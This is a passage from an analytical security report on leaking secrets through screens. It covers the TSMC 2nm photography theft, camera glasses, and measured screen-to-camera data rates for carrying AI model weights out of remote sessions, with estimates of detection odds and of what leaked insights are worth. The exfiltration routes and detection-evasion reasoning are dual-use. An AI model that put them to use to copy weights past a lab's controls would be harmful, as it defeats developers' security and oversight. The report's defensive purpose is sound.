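Two TSMC engineers, Wu Ping-chun and Ko Yi-ping, were among those who helped Chen. They opened internal files on their work laptops and he photographed the screens with his phone, according to 香港中通社's *台積電洩密案 兩前工程師各判10年、6年徒刑* (2026). 快科技's *台积电泄密案新进展* (2026) adds that they met in restaurants and private homes, where the engineers logged in to TSMC's database remotely. The first press accounts differed. TrendForce's *TSMC’s 2nm Data Leak Exposes Fragile Triangle* (2025), citing Taiwan's *Economic Daily News*, described employees logging in from home and taking the photographs themselves.

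A third engineer, Chen Wei-chieh, photographed confidential material himself from May 2024 to June 2025 and sent it to Chen Li-ming. He had no permission to use the database, so he borrowed an unwitting colleague's account and password, 香港中通社 reports. Some of the material concerned TSMC's 14-angstrom process, the generation after 2-nanometre, according to *TSMC trade secrets case yields first convictions in Taiwan* (Bruyas, 2026).

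Sending a file is easier than photographing it on a screen. The TSMC engineers took photographs anyway, so the company's file controls were probably working, or at least the engineers thought they were. In both arrangements, the login belonged to someone who was allowed to see the material.

#### How much they took

Press reports disagree about how many photographs were taken in the TSMC 2nm leak. TrendForce gave "hundreds", other reports gave about 400, and TechNode, a technology news site, said that a former engineer surnamed Chen took more than 700. 快科技 counted more than ten documents instead. TrendForce's *TSMC’s 2nm Leak Update* (2025) cites a newspaper report that twelve pages contained what Taiwanese law calls national core key technology. The photograph totals of 400 and 700 can't both be right, but either could be consistent with the document and page counts, because a document can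 run to many pages and a thief may photograph each page more than once.

The amount of data is small whichever count is used. If every photograph had held a full 4.8 kB of text, 400 would have contained 1.9 MB and 700 would have contained 3.4 MB. The twelve legally sensitive pages would have come to less than 60 kB. These figures are rough because diagrams and charts don't convert neatly into characters. At one photograph every five seconds, 700 would have taken just under an hour.

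#### How TSMC noticed

The *Economic Daily News* reported that the employees repeatedly opened confidential 2-nanometre data in logins that each lasted exactly three minutes, and that this regularity led TSMC to investigate. At one photograph every five seconds, a three-minute login leaves time for 36, so 700 photographs would need about twenty logins. Bruyas reports a less detailed account from prosecutors, who said TSMC's internal monitoring found "abnormal access" to confidential files. The exact three-minute figure may be true, but it comes from a newspaper report published in the first days of the case.

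Chen Li-ming made his first requests in August 2023, so the scheme ran for almost two years before TSMC filed a criminal complaint on 8 July 2025. Investigators carried out searches and interviews from 25 to 28 July. Monitoring like this can identify the people responsible and may stop them from taking more, but it can't prevent a loss that needs only an hour of photography in total.

The participants also tried to remove the evidence. Chen Li-ming deleted messages, according to a March 2026 detention ruling by Taiwan's Intellectual Property and Commercial Court (智慧財產及商業法院, *刑事裁定 114年度刑國營訴字第1號*, 2026). Chen Wei-chieh replaced his phone and work computer when he learned of the investigation. The evidence against him included TSMC's account and monitoring records, chat messages and the photographed screens. At Tokyo Electron Taiwan, employee Lu Yi-yin deleted image files that Chen Li-ming had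 made. The files later reappeared for unexplained reasons, and she told her employer, which told the investigators.

#### Charges and verdicts

Prosecutors charged Chen Li-ming, Wu and Ko in August 2025 with offences that included stealing trade secrets and using national core technologies outside Taiwan. They asked for prison terms of 14, nine and seven years. They later charged Chen Wei-chieh, Lu and Tokyo Electron Taiwan, which they accused of failing to supervise Chen Li-ming properly.

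On 27 April 2026, the court sentenced Chen Li-ming to ten years for five offences, four of photographing files and one of receiving files from Chen Wei-chieh. Chen Wei-chieh received six years, Wu three and Ko two. Bruyas reports that Wu and Ko had confessed and obtained TSMC's written forgiveness, while Chen Wei-chieh admitted only the "objective facts". Lu received a suspended ten-month sentence for destroying evidence.

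The court fined Tokyo Electron Taiwan NT$150 million, about US$5 million, but suspended the fine on condition that the company pay NT$100 million to TSMC and NT$50 million to the treasury. The company said it would not appeal (Lee, 2026, *Tokyo Electron's Taiwan unit says it will not appeal ruling*). On 30 July, the Supreme Court rejected both Chens' appeals, which made their sentences final. Lu's appeal was still pending that day (Focus Taiwan, *Ex-TSMC employees receive final sentences in trade secret leak case*).

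Opinions differ on how much harm the photographs did. TSMC told the court that Tokyo Electron Taiwan was a supplier, not a competitor, and that the secrets had gone no further than that company and its Japanese parent. TSMC buys machines from Tokyo Electron and had reached a settlement with it, so it had some reason to treat the matter as closed. TrendForce reports that industry sources quoted in the Taiwanese press said no single module or parameter would let a rival reproduce a production line. But the same sources thought data on yield, the share of chips that work, could greatly speed up a competitor's mass production. The court stressed the danger to Taiwan's industry if the secrets had spread.

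#### A second engineer, working alone

TSMC has had at least one other case, which is closer to the situation of a researcher at home. *刑事裁定 115年度刑營聲字第5號* (2026), a ruling by Taiwan's Intellectual Property and Commercial Court, describes an engineer who photographed his computer screen with his phone. The secrets concerned an older process for making power-management chips. TSMC's recording of his remote session showed him about to open a presentation at 7.45 p.m. on 10 December 2024 and looking at page 24 a minute later. TSMC said that page matched images in its evidence.

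The recording could show the page on his screen but not the phone in his hand, so the connection came from matching the page to a photograph. 三立新聞網's *離職前翻拍「製程機密」台積電資深工程師觸重罪…他還被競業條款束縛* (September 2026) reported the outcome of what appears to be the same case. The engineer, who had confessed and had no criminal record, received a suspended sentence with two years' probation and had to pay NT$300,000, a much lighter result than in the 2-nanometre case.

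During these proceedings, the engineer and his lawyer needed to read the stolen secrets to prepare a defence. The court let them view the material only on equipment and in rooms that it provided, without taking notes or photographs, but set no limit on how long or how often they could look. Under these rules, they could take information away only by memorising it.

### Whether anyone notices

All the times in the table assume that nobody interrupts. The 2016 visual-hacking trials tested whether people in offices would interrupt, and 91 per cent of the hacking attempts succeeded. The Ponemon Institute, an American research firm, ran the trials, and 3M paid for them. 3M had a commercial interest in alarming results because it sells filters that make screens hard to read from the side.

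In the experiment, a security specialist posed as a temporary worker at each company. In full view of the staff, he walked around looking at desks and screens, picked up documents marked confidential and photographed a screen with his phone. He obtained an average of 3.9 pieces of sensitive information per trial across 157 trials, and about half of what he collected came from screens. Staff did not challenge or report him in 68 per cent of trials.

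Success required only one piece of information, such as a password or a financial document, so the 91 per cent figure is less impressive than it sounds. The specialist used a phone in a room full of employees, and people rarely intervened. That matters more for u, the share of time when copying is possible. A researcher working alone at home has no colleagues to notice, so u depends mainly on how often she can open the material without the lab finding it odd.

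Camera glasses make it even less likely that anyone will notice a person photographing a screen. Ray-Ban Meta glasses look much like ordinary spectacles and take 12-megapixel photographs. EssilorLuxottica, which makes them with Meta, reported selling more than seven million pairs of smart glasses in 2025, so wearing a pair is no longer unusual. A small light on the frame comes on during recording, but the news site 404 Media reported in October 2025 that a hobbyist was disabling it for customers for about $60.

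The glasses improve u more than R, because most of the pixels in their wide-angle picture show the room. Suppose the camera covers 75 degrees with 3,024 pixels, and its wearer sits 60 cm from a laptop screen 30 cm wide and 19 cm high. The screen then takes up only about 1,130 by 725 pixels of the picture. If it shows 60 lines of text, each line is 12 pixels high, close to the limit for reliable recognition. A phone held so that the screen fills the frame gives each line about 50 pixels.

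Someone wearing the glasses would therefore get more errors per page, or have to enlarge the text and take more pictures. At 30 lines per picture, photographing the training pipeline would take 1,000 pictures instead of 500, or 83 minutes at the same pace. She could spread the pictures over weeks of ordinary reading without picking up a phone. A ban on phones would not cover the glasses unless the lab explicitly included them, and a webcam used to detect raised phones would show only a person who appeared to be working.

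## Testing whether model weights could leave through the picture

Photographing the reference model as text would take 132 years, mainly because text uses so little of what a screen can show. Someone who can run programs on the remote machine could instead display the data as a machine-readable pattern, like a QR code, that changes many times a second while a device records it automatically. If terabytes can leave by screen at all, they would leave this way, so this is the right case for testing the claim that they can't.

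### What the display and the session can carry

A 4K display has 3,840 × 2,160 pixels, about 8.3 million, and normally uses 24 bits for the colour of each one. At 60 frames a second, the most data it could show is

3,840 × 2,160 × 24 × 60 ≈ 11.9 billion bits per second

or 11.9 Gbit/s, which is about 1.5 GB per second. The 2 TB reference model would cross such a screen in 22 minutes. No camera could record it that accurately, but the figure does show that the screen itself is no barrier. Whatever keeps the weights in has to lie somewhere else between the file and the recording device.

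In a remote session, the connection is a much tighter limit. Few home connections could carry 11.9 Gbit/s, so the remote machine uses lossy compression on the picture. Microsoft recommends 15 Mbit/s for a 4K session at 30 frames a second and 5 Mbit/s for a 1,920 × 1,080 display. Without compression, the 4K session would need about 6 Gbit/s, so the connection carries roughly one bit for every 400 the screen displays.

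The laptop fills the whole screen from those few bits, but however detailed the picture looks, it contains no more of the weights than the stream did. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026) applies the same reasoning to egress limits, which are enforced caps on how much data may leave a protected system in a given time. If only 10 GB leaves a data centre, nobody can have stolen more than 10 GB, whatever method they used.

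At 20 Mbit/s, a little more than Microsoft recommends for 4K, sending 2 TB would take at least 9.3 days. Many sessions would be slower. Microsoft measured full-screen video on a 1,920 × 1,080 display at 7.5 to 8.5 Mbit/s in its default graphics mode and 2.5 to 3.1 Mbit/s in another. At the midpoints of those ranges, the minimum rises to about 23 days and 66 days.

The 9.3-day figure, though, assumes a data rate that the software doesn't guarantee. Microsoft's protocol has no fixed cap by default and uses whatever bandwidth is free on the network. Patterns that encode weights would also look nearly random, and such images are about the hardest to compress, so they would push the session's data rate towards the top of its range. At 100 Mbit/s, the minimum copying time would fall below two days. A lab that wants to rely on a figure like this has to enforce a cap itself and count all its sessions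 together, because ten people copying different parts of the file would need a tenth of the time.

Nobody could use the video stream's full capacity to carry data. Video compression preserves what viewers notice and blurs or drops fine detail, where a dense pattern would hold most of its data. Security researchers have still moved files out of remote desktops through the picture alone, so compression slows this kind of leak but doesn't prevent it.

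The session's maximum rate matters most when hostile software on the laptop records the screen, since no lens is involved. A camera pointed at the screen can't exceed that rate either, and in practice it captures data much more slowly.

### What cameras have recorded

The fastest sustained rates for visible patterns come from independent software developers. An open-source barcode project reports 850 kbit/s, or about 106 kB/s, from a computer monitor to a smartphone camera. At that rate, copying the 2 TB reference model would take 218 days. Tom's Hardware's *Streaming QR codes at 60 FPS achieves nearly 190 KB/s data rate* describes another developer's tests between two phones. The transfer rate was 186 to 190 kB/s when both phones were completely still and about 128 kB/s when handheld. The model would take 122 days to copy at 190 kB/s and 181 days at the handheld rate.

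These are the developers' own measurements, and they come from small files. An earlier version of the barcode project's documentation set a maximum of 33 MB per file, which takes about five minutes at 106 kB/s. The reference model would fill more than 60,000 files of that size. The rate may not hold for four months, because the camera would have to stay powered, cool and in exactly the same place throughout. The 122 days is therefore best read as how quickly current consumer equipment could finish the transfer if nothing went wrong.

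Academic tests give slower rates but describe their conditions better. In *RescQR* (2023), Han, Xie and colleagues sent 804 kbit/s from a screen to a phone 50 cm away. Half of that, 402 kbit/s, was usable data, so sending the 2 TB reference model would take 1.3 years. *Motion-Aware Optical Camera Communication with Event Cameras* (2024) used a sensor that registers changes in brightness instead of taking whole pictures, so it can follow a fast-changing screen. Fixed in place 1.25 metres from the display, the camera received at most 114 kbit/s in runs of about 15 seconds. At that rate, sending the model would take 4.5 years.

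Perli (2010), in a master's thesis at MIT, reported a far higher rate than any of these, up to 12 Mbit/s at a distance of 10 metres, which would move 2 TB in 15 days. He calculated it by measuring how much data he could read from individual pictures and multiplying by 30 pictures a second. His high-resolution stills camera couldn't shoot that fast, so he never transferred data at 12 Mbit/s. The result does suggest that a better camera could cut the transfer time well below 122 days. The remote session might then become the bottleneck, since 12 Mbit/s is more than twice the bandwidth Microsoft recommends for an ordinary display.

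#### Patterns hidden in video

A visible pattern that covers the screen is obviously not work. Engineers have also built systems that hide data in ordinary video by changing the picture too slightly for most viewers to notice. They designed these systems for uses such as subtitles and interactive television, where the picture has to stay pleasant to watch.

*DeepLight* (Tran, Jayatilaka and colleagues, 2021) achieved 4.7 kbit/s of usable data with a camera on a tripod one metre from the screen. Copying the reference model at that rate would take 108 years, not much better than photographing hexadecimal. In a test with a sparser pattern, seven volunteers held a phone by hand, and most received about 1 kbit/s. One did much worse because their shaking hands blurred the image.

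Other hidden patterns could take far less than 108 years. Han and colleagues compared their own system with two other hidden ones, and the ratios they give imply usable rates of roughly 130 and 200 kbit/s for those two. At those rates, 2 TB would take between 2.5 and four years, though the faster system also sends some of its data as sound.

Tran and colleagues give reasons to doubt that these systems would do so well on an ordinary screen. They cite a rate of only 0.24 kbit/s for the slower of the two at 1.8 metres. When they recreated its patterns on a common 60 Hz display, viewers rated the picture 2.5 out of 5 on average, between "it's bad" and "it could be better". The picture flickers more as a system hides more data. A few years is still the safer planning figure, because a thief alone in a room may not care about picture quality.

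Hidden patterns can be read very reliably when they carry almost no data. *Revelio* (Mohamed Nishar, Kudekar and colleagues, 2025) recovered a 16-bit code without errors from a three-second recording of a television at distances up to two metres. That is about five bits per second, which is enough to label a video but far too slow to copy a file.

#### Emissions from the video cable

A recording device can capture data without seeing the screen. *TrojPix* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used radio emissions from a monitor's video cable to send data 20 metres at a peak of 8.1 Mbit/s, although a 10 MB file moved at only about 2 Mbit/s. The method needs malicious software already running on the computer attached to the monitor. For someone working remotely, that computer is the laptop, which has only the picture and not the weights file, so the session's limit applies to this route too.

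### Why cameras fall so far short

The best sustained camera rate is 190 kB/s (1.5 Mbit/s), about one eight-thousandth of what a 4K display could show. The loss has several causes, most of which get worse as the pattern gets denser.

The camera has to tell each element of the pattern from its neighbours. As the camera moves away from the screen, each element covers fewer points on the sensor, and slight blur merges neighbouring elements. Han and colleagues found that moving the camera from 50 to 80 cm away cut the usable rate of their colour patterns by between 20 and 60 per cent. Focus is another source of variation. *A Systematic Scheme for Measuring the Performance of the Display-Camera Channel* (Chen and Mow, 2015) notes that a phone's autofocus may settle differently on each attempt, even if neither device has moved.

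Viewing the screen from one side turns its rectangle into a trapezoid and squeezes the far edge. In Tran and colleagues' tests at one metre, 0.4 per cent of frames failed from straight ahead, 5.6 per cent at 45 degrees and 76 per cent at 60 degrees. Part of the increase was due to their panel, a type that looks poor from the side. Chen and Mow found that at high data rates, a change of 2 degrees or 3 cm could noticeably alter the result. Published rates therefore tend to reflect careful alignment, and a hidden camera would probably do worse.

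Moiré is more damaging here than in photographs of text, because a decoder can mistake the waves for part of the pattern. Chen and Mow note that a small vibration in the screen or camera can change the moiré completely. Room lighting can also cause data loss. Fujihashi, Koike-Akino and colleagues (2020), in *High-Throughput Visual MIMO Systems for Screen-Camera Communications*, shone spotlights at the screen and found that a colour version of Perli's system lost 55 to 62 per cent of its data per frame. Their own system, which corrects for stray light and for colours mixing in the camera, lost 21 to 27 per cent.

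Timing also limits how much data a camera can capture from a screen. A screen redraws its picture line by line, and a phone camera usually reads its sensor line by line, but the two are not synchronized. One captured frame may contain the top of one pattern, the bottom of the next and a blurred band between them. Changing the pattern faster produces more of these mixed frames, so beyond some point it reduces the amount of usable data. For two earlier systems that Han and colleagues used as comparisons, that point was about 20 patterns per second with a camera recording 60 frames per second.

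These are all engineering problems, and engineers are making progress on them. Data transfer by camera has been getting faster for more than a decade, so a lab can't count on it staying slow. Han and colleagues recover data from mixed frames that earlier systems threw away. Fujihashi and colleagues report 3.3 to 3.8 times the data rate of existing methods at distances of 60 to 160 cm.

### Transfer times for weights

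The table converts these rates into the time needed to copy the full reference model and the 125 GB compressed version. All the times assume nonstop copying (u = 1). The camera rates come from screens that showed the pattern directly, so compression in a remote session could lower them.

| Route and conditions | Usable rate | 2 TB | 125 GB |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4K display at 60 frames/s, no compression or errors | 11.9 Gbit/s | 22 minutes | 84 seconds |
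| Remote session, ceiling at 20 Mbit/s | 20 Mbit/s | 9.3 days | 14 hours |
| Remote session, ceiling at 5 Mbit/s | 5 Mbit/s | 37 days | 2.3 days |
| Visible pattern, 10 m, calculated from single pictures | 12 Mbit/s | 15 days | 23 hours |
| Visible pattern, phone to phone, both still | 190 kB/s | 122 days | 7.6 days |
| Visible pattern, phone to phone, handheld | 128 kB/s | 181 days | 11 days |
| Visible pattern, monitor to phone | 106 kB/s | 218 days | 14 days |
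| Visible pattern, 50 cm, academic test | 402 kbit/s | 1.3 years | 29 days |
| Hidden pattern, 1 m, camera on tripod | 4.7 kbit/s | 108 years | 6.7 years |
| Photographs of hexadecimal text, one every 5 s | 480 bytes/s | 132 years | 8 years |

Compression shortens the transfer more than any improvement in the camera so far. At 190 kB/s, it cuts the time from four months to just over a week. The speculative 12.5 GB copy, if it worked, would take about 18 hours. A lab could reasonably doubt that either compressed copy would work, but would be unwise to base a workspace's security on that doubt.

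If copying is limited to a 40-hour working week, every time in the table becomes 4.2 times as long. At 190 kB/s, the full model would then take about 73 weeks and the compressed copy less than five. But automatic recording doesn't need anyone at the desk, so office hours limit copying only if the session closes at night.

Smaller files would take much less time at the same rates. The smallest fine-tuning adapter in the earlier examples, at 11 MB, would take about a minute at 190 kB/s, and the 171 MB one would take 15 minutes. The slowness of cameras therefore gives no useful protection to a company whose main asset is an adapter for an open model.

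### What a thief would also need

A theft succeeds only if the route is fast enough, the session can read the weights, the user can run code that displays them, and nobody notices the copying until it is finished.

Published estimates often take read access for granted, so it is easy to overlook. Brown and colleagues, for example, assume that the attacker can already read unencrypted weights. Someone with screen-only access may not be able to. A researcher who sends prompts to a model, or submits training jobs for other machines to run, may not need to open the weights file, and if her account can't read it, the capture rate is irrelevant. A lab that meets only RAND's Level 2 may still be granting read access to people who never use it.

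The ability to run code is harder to take away, because researchers write and run their own programs as part of the job. A thief needs it to convert the file into patterns and put them on the screen. A desktop that opens only approved applications, such as one set up for reading documents, might prevent this. For the 125 GB copy, the thief also has to run the compression job first, which is another chance to get caught.

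Brown and colleagues offer a simple way to think about detection. If the defender has the same chance p of noticing the theft each day, the chance of finishing unnoticed after T days is

(1 − p)ᵀ

With a 1 per cent daily chance of detection, a 122-day theft of the full model succeeds 29 per cent of the time, and a 7.6-day theft of a compressed copy succeeds 93 per cent of the time. At 5 per cent, those figures fall to 0.2 per cent and 68 per cent. Monitoring that adequately protects the full model could therefore be far too weak to protect a compressed copy.

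The formula's weakness is that Brown and colleagues, for simplicity, assume the same chance of detection every day. A monitoring rule that can recognise a screen full of rapidly changing patterns will probably do so on the first day. If no such rule exists, the hundredth day may be no riskier for the thief than the first. The formula is more useful for showing why duration matters than for predicting whether a particular theft would succeed.

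Visible patterns would be obvious to anyone in the room and in any recording of the session. If an intruder were behind the theft, the honest researcher would see the patterns on her own screen whenever she was at her desk. The traffic would look unusual too. A session carrying 190 kB/s of stolen data needs at least 1.5 Mbit/s, ten times or more what Microsoft measured for someone editing a Word document. An hour at that rate proves little, because browsing a website full of images can use 6 Mbit/s. But a week without a pause would be hard to explain as work, because ordinary users stop to read, eat and sleep, and Microsoft puts an idle session at 0.3 kbit/s.

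Hidden patterns would avoid the first of these signs but would send data much more slowly. They would still have to run for months or years to send even the compressed copy.

The claim that weights are too large to leave by screen therefore holds for photographs of text, even if nobody is watching, but not for automated capture. Automated capture could take the reference model in months, or a compressed copy in days, unless the lab has configured the workspace to withhold the weights, prevent the code from running or detect the copying in time.

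## Judging what a small leak of code or ideas is worth

Settings, code and ideas can be small enough to capture with a camera, but how much a leak matters depends on who receives it. The same settings might save a rival developer months of experiments but be useless to someone who has never trained a model. A lab can't guard every screen equally, so it needs some way to rank the information its screens show.

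### What counts as an insight

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues define an algorithmic insight as something new that makes a material difference at any stage of a model's life. Some insights apply before or during training, such as a new architecture or a better way to clean data. Others improve a model after its main training, such as reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains the model on people's judgements of its answers. The definition also covers ways to run a finished model faster or more cheaply. It excludes public knowledge, unless a lab has built it into a proprietary implementation, so routine pipeline code does not count.

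An insight can be described by six properties. Four of them (size, access, medium and observability) affect how easily it gets out. Access is how many staff need the insight for their work, and medium is where it exists, such as in code, in slides or only in someone's head. Observability is how much outsiders can infer from the product. The idea of a reasoning model, which works through a problem before answering, became obvious once customers could use one, but outsiders may be unable to detect a subtle training trick.

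An insight is worth more to a thief if it works on other models, chips and tasks, and if it has a long shelf life. Its shelf life ends when a better technique replaces it or somebody else discovers it.

Once text is legible on a screen in someone's home, its size and medium do little more to protect it. The most useful way to rank its value is then by how easily a rival could apply it to its own work, how long it would stay useful, and whether the rival could work it out from the product, since photographing it would then gain the rival little.

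Brass-Gershovich and colleagues found no strong correlation between an insight's strategic value and how easy the insight is to defend. Their example is the transformer, the architecture behind most current language models. Workshop participants said that such a compact idea could leak through an overheard phone call or a chat at a party.

This is an expert impression. Nobody scored a sample of insights for value and ease of defence, and the report does not measure the harm from particular thefts. Most of the twenty participants were security specialists, and the list of their expertise has just one entry for AI research, so they were better placed to judge how secrets escape than what each secret is worth. But a lab deciding what to protect only needs to know that some very valuable insights are small, and the transformer is enough to show that.

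The participants worried most about human contact, including recruitment by spies and careless talk at conferences. A researcher who understands a one-paragraph idea can repeat it from memory, however the lab restricts her screen. Screen restrictions therefore do more to protect material that is hard to remember, such as a page of exact settings.

### Putting a price on an insight

Better algorithms let a lab do more with the same computing power (compute). Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance halved about every eight months, based on language models evaluated from 2012 to 2023. That is a factor of 2^(12/8), or 2.8, per year, which they round to three. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic, put the factor at about four at a Council on Foreign Relations event in March 2025, according to the transcript,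 *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*.

Later work challenges the idea that everyone gets the same benefit. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues tested important innovations on small models and surveyed the literature for others. They could explain less than a 100-fold gain between 2012 and 2023, compared with the 22,000-fold gain estimated by earlier work. At larger scale, most of the gain they could explain came from replacing the older LSTM design with the transformer, whose advantage grows with compute. An insight of this kind is worth far more to a company with a huge data centre than to a university group.

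With that caution, the threefold figure can convert a saving in compute into time. If an insight cuts the compute needed by a fraction s, it is worth

ln(1 / (1 − s)) / ln 3

years of average progress. A 10 per cent saving is worth about five weeks, and a 50 per cent saving is worth between seven and eight months.

In the same talk, Amodei said of algorithmic secrets that "there are $100 million secrets that are a few lines of code". He gave no example, and he had a reason to stress their value because he was asking for government help against industrial espionage. The figure is still plausible, since a company about to spend $1 billion on training would save $100 million if a change cut its compute by 10 per cent.

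The value to a particular recipient can be estimated roughly as

V = C × s × t × p

where C is the recipient's yearly spending on training, s is the share of it that the insight saves, t is the number of years before the recipient would have found the insight anyway or stopped needing it, and p is the chance of making it work. For a company that spends $1 billion a year, a 10 per cent saving that lasts six months and has an even chance of working is worth $25 million. For one that spends $10 million, it is worth $250,000. The formula doesn't count the value of reaching the market sooner or of training a better model for the same money, so it probably gives too low a figure for a close rival.

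### Stolen weights and stolen insights

A thief with a complete set of weights has a working model straight away. She needs enough chips to run it, but she doesn't need a research team. The developer will later release better models, though, and the stolen copy won't improve unless somebody trains it further.

A leaked insight can improve every model the recipient trains afterwards. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues conclude that some insights are strategically more valuable than any single model. In their example, an adversary who obtained the core of RLHF before its inventors published it could have made each new language model much more useful, starting with whatever it was already training.

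That conclusion applies mainly to organisations that train large models. A criminal group might get far more from the weights than from code or ideas. Techniques used after training are an exception, because a small team can apply them to an open model that someone else paid to train. Stolen weights can also reveal some of the ideas behind a model, since the file shows parts of its design.

### One photograph of a training configuration

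Suppose a researcher working from home has a configuration file open in her session, and someone photographs it. The top of the screen shows the architecture, which has 80 layers and 512 experts, eight of them active at a time. Below that is the mix of training data: 45 per cent web pages, 25 per cent code, 12 per cent maths and science, 10 per cent books and 8 per cent text written by other models. The last few lines set the learning rate, which controls how much the model changes at each step. It rises to 0.0002 over the first 2,000 steps, stays there for most of training and then falls almost to zero. All these values are invented.

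A team that already trains large models could quickly build an untrained model with this architecture, because developers of open models publish similar designs and the code to run them. The architecture may therefore be the least valuable part of the photograph, unless the design is unusual.

The learning-rate schedule is easy to copy but may not work elsewhere. A peak learning rate of 0.0002 suits a particular batch size (the amount of text processed between updates to the model) and a particular optimiser (the rule for making those updates). With a different batch size or optimiser, the same peak might make training slow or unstable. The schedule's general shape is more likely to carry over than its exact numbers.

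The data proportions are harder to guess from outside and may have cost a lot to find. If the lab tried 100 mixtures on small models, each at 0.1 per cent of the cost of the final training run, finding the five percentages cost a tenth of a full run. A rival that started from them and tested only ten similar mixtures would save 9 per cent of the cost of a full run. It would still lack the lab's data and the filters used to choose web pages, so its own best mixture might be different.

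The photograph also does not show the software that coordinates thousands of chips, the fixes for failures during training, or anything done to the model afterwards. The team could not rebuild the lab's model from the photograph, but they could use it to skip some experiments.

It would also have to guess whether the settings were any good, since the researcher might have been looking at a run that failed last week. A results table on the same screen would show how well the run had worked and which other ideas the lab had tried and dropped. One of the themes Brass-Gershovich and colleagues looked for in the workshop discussions was the importance of knowing what does not work.

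Failed experiments can account for much of a model's cost. The Chinese developer DeepSeek reported spending $5.6 million on compute for the final training run of its V3 model, excluding earlier research and trials. Outside analysts cited by Brass-Gershovich and colleagues put the company's total hardware spending at well over $500 million. That hardware also served other projects, so the difference doesn't measure the cost of V3's research, but the final run was clearly a small part of the company's spending.

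For a rival that already trains large models, a lab might rank the contents of a screen like this:

| On the screen | What the rival gains | What it still lacks | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Results of twenty experiments, with settings | Knows which ideas to try and which to skip | Proof that the results hold for its own models | High |
| Unusual function that cuts training cost | A technique it can test at once | Any related changes elsewhere in the code | High if the saving is large |
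| Data proportions | A good starting point for its own tests | The data and filters | Medium to high |
| Learning-rate schedule | A shape to copy | Batch size and optimiser | Medium |
| Architecture table | A design it can build | Everything the model learned in training | Low if similar designs are public |
| Ordinary pipeline code | Some engineering time | The systems the code was written for | Low |

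The rankings would change for another recipient. A company that only adapts open models would have little use for the learning-rate schedule but might value a method for training a model on customer feedback. The rankings also depend on how complete the leak is. In a fictional scenario, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues value a full training recipe, including the settings, the lab's techniques and the analysis behind them, at hundreds of millions of dollars in saved compute.

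### Limits on using a stolen idea

Some skills are hard to write down. In a 1974 study, the sociologist Harry Collins followed British laboratories trying to build a new type of laser. None succeeded using written instructions alone, and those that succeeded had been in contact with people who had already built one. Training a large model involves similar judgement, such as recognising early that a run is going wrong. But software is easier to reproduce than a laser because a copied function is identical to the original. A rival can also hire people with the missing skill, as CXMT did with former Samsung staff.

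A technique may also depend on the lab's own systems. A function that speeds up training on one type of chip might do nothing on another, and a data filter might rely on an internal model that the thief doesn't have. Infrastructure code is the most dependent on these systems and general ideas the least, which is another reason to rank insights by how well they would work elsewhere.

A shortage of compute is harder to overcome. Amodei argued that however efficient algorithms become, a company with more chips can still train a better model. A stolen recipe for a billion-dollar training run gives little direct help to a thief with a million dollars, but the leak could still do harm if she sold the recipe to a company or government with enough chips.

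A leak is valuable only until the rival would have made the same discovery itself. If that would have taken three months, the theft saves at most three months. Amodei described DeepSeek as the first Chinese company to produce the same kind of engineering innovations as the leading American developers. Toner (2026), an AI policy specialist, called Chinese AI researchers "genuinely innovative" in written testimony to the US Senate Judiciary Committee and warned against assuming that their progress rests solely on theft. She also said that American companies' algorithmic secrets were vulnerable to hackers and insiders.

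These limits make most leaks less valuable, but they make the least difference to a well-funded competitor with experienced staff and plenty of chips. This is also the kind of recipient a frontier lab has most reason to fear.

### When AI can write the code

A thief who had only a description of a technique used to need programmers to turn it into working software. AI models can now do much of that work. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, measures their ability by time horizon. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines this as the length of task, in human expert time, that a model is predicted to have a 50% chance of completing. Time horizons doubled every four months in METR's original results, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In May 2026, METR warned that measurements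 above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it then had. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues added much longer tasks and found that abilities relevant to AI research were still growing fast (*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, 2026).

The same models do worse when a task calls for judgement. METR asked them to design new tests of AI ability, and its staff considered none of the designs useful, Newsroom America reports. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

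AI models that can write code probably make leaked ideas more useful. They are much better suited to building a technique that someone has already described than to choosing a promising research direction, which takes judgement. A photograph of a results table would show a rival which direction to pursue, and a model could write the code. The rival might then need only a paragraph that takes three minutes to type, instead of a pipeline that takes 100 hours.

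Exact code would still help, because a leaked paragraph may omit the detail that makes the technique work, whereas METR's tasks are self-contained and come with clear instructions. METR also reports that AI agents perform substantially worse when graders assess all of their work, not just what an automatic test can check. An AI model can write a training program in hours, but testing whether a technique works on a very large model still takes an expensive training run.

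None of METR's tests measured how well a model can rebuild a secret technique from a leaked description. A lab could test this by giving an AI agent a screenshot of the lab's work, without access to the original code, and measuring how much of the improvement the agent recovers. The result would estimate p in the value formula better than a guess would.

AI also shortens the time a secret stays valuable, because rivals can use it to make their own discoveries. In November 2026, METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives the uncertainty range as roughly 1.3 to 3 times and reports that METR attributes most of the increase to AI helping with the research. If algorithmic progress doubled in speed everywhere, a 10 per cent saving in compute would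 be worth two and a half weeks of progress instead of five. A lab that releases new models every few months could still gain from a lead that short.

### What Anthropic chose to hide

Labs rarely say which of their findings they consider valuable, but the same METR study gives an indication. Anthropic let METR interview staff and see measurements from training, benchmark scores for unreleased models and forecasts for a future model. Anthropic could remove non-public information from the published version. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers".

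METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk, but it had trouble even describing some of the missing evidence without revealing what Anthropic wanted to protect. Mowshowitz notes that the removed material included the analysis of what might slow further progress.

The redactions show what Anthropic thought was sensitive, not what a rival could have done with it. A company may also want to hide figures that would embarrass it or worry investors, and Newsroom America notes that Anthropic had recently sold shares to the public. But the stated reason for the redactions concerns findings and measurements, much of which would fit on a few screens. A lab that also considers such information sensitive should protect an internal results dashboard at least as carefully as its training code, even though the dashboard contains no runnable code.

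## Choosing controls on what the screen can carry

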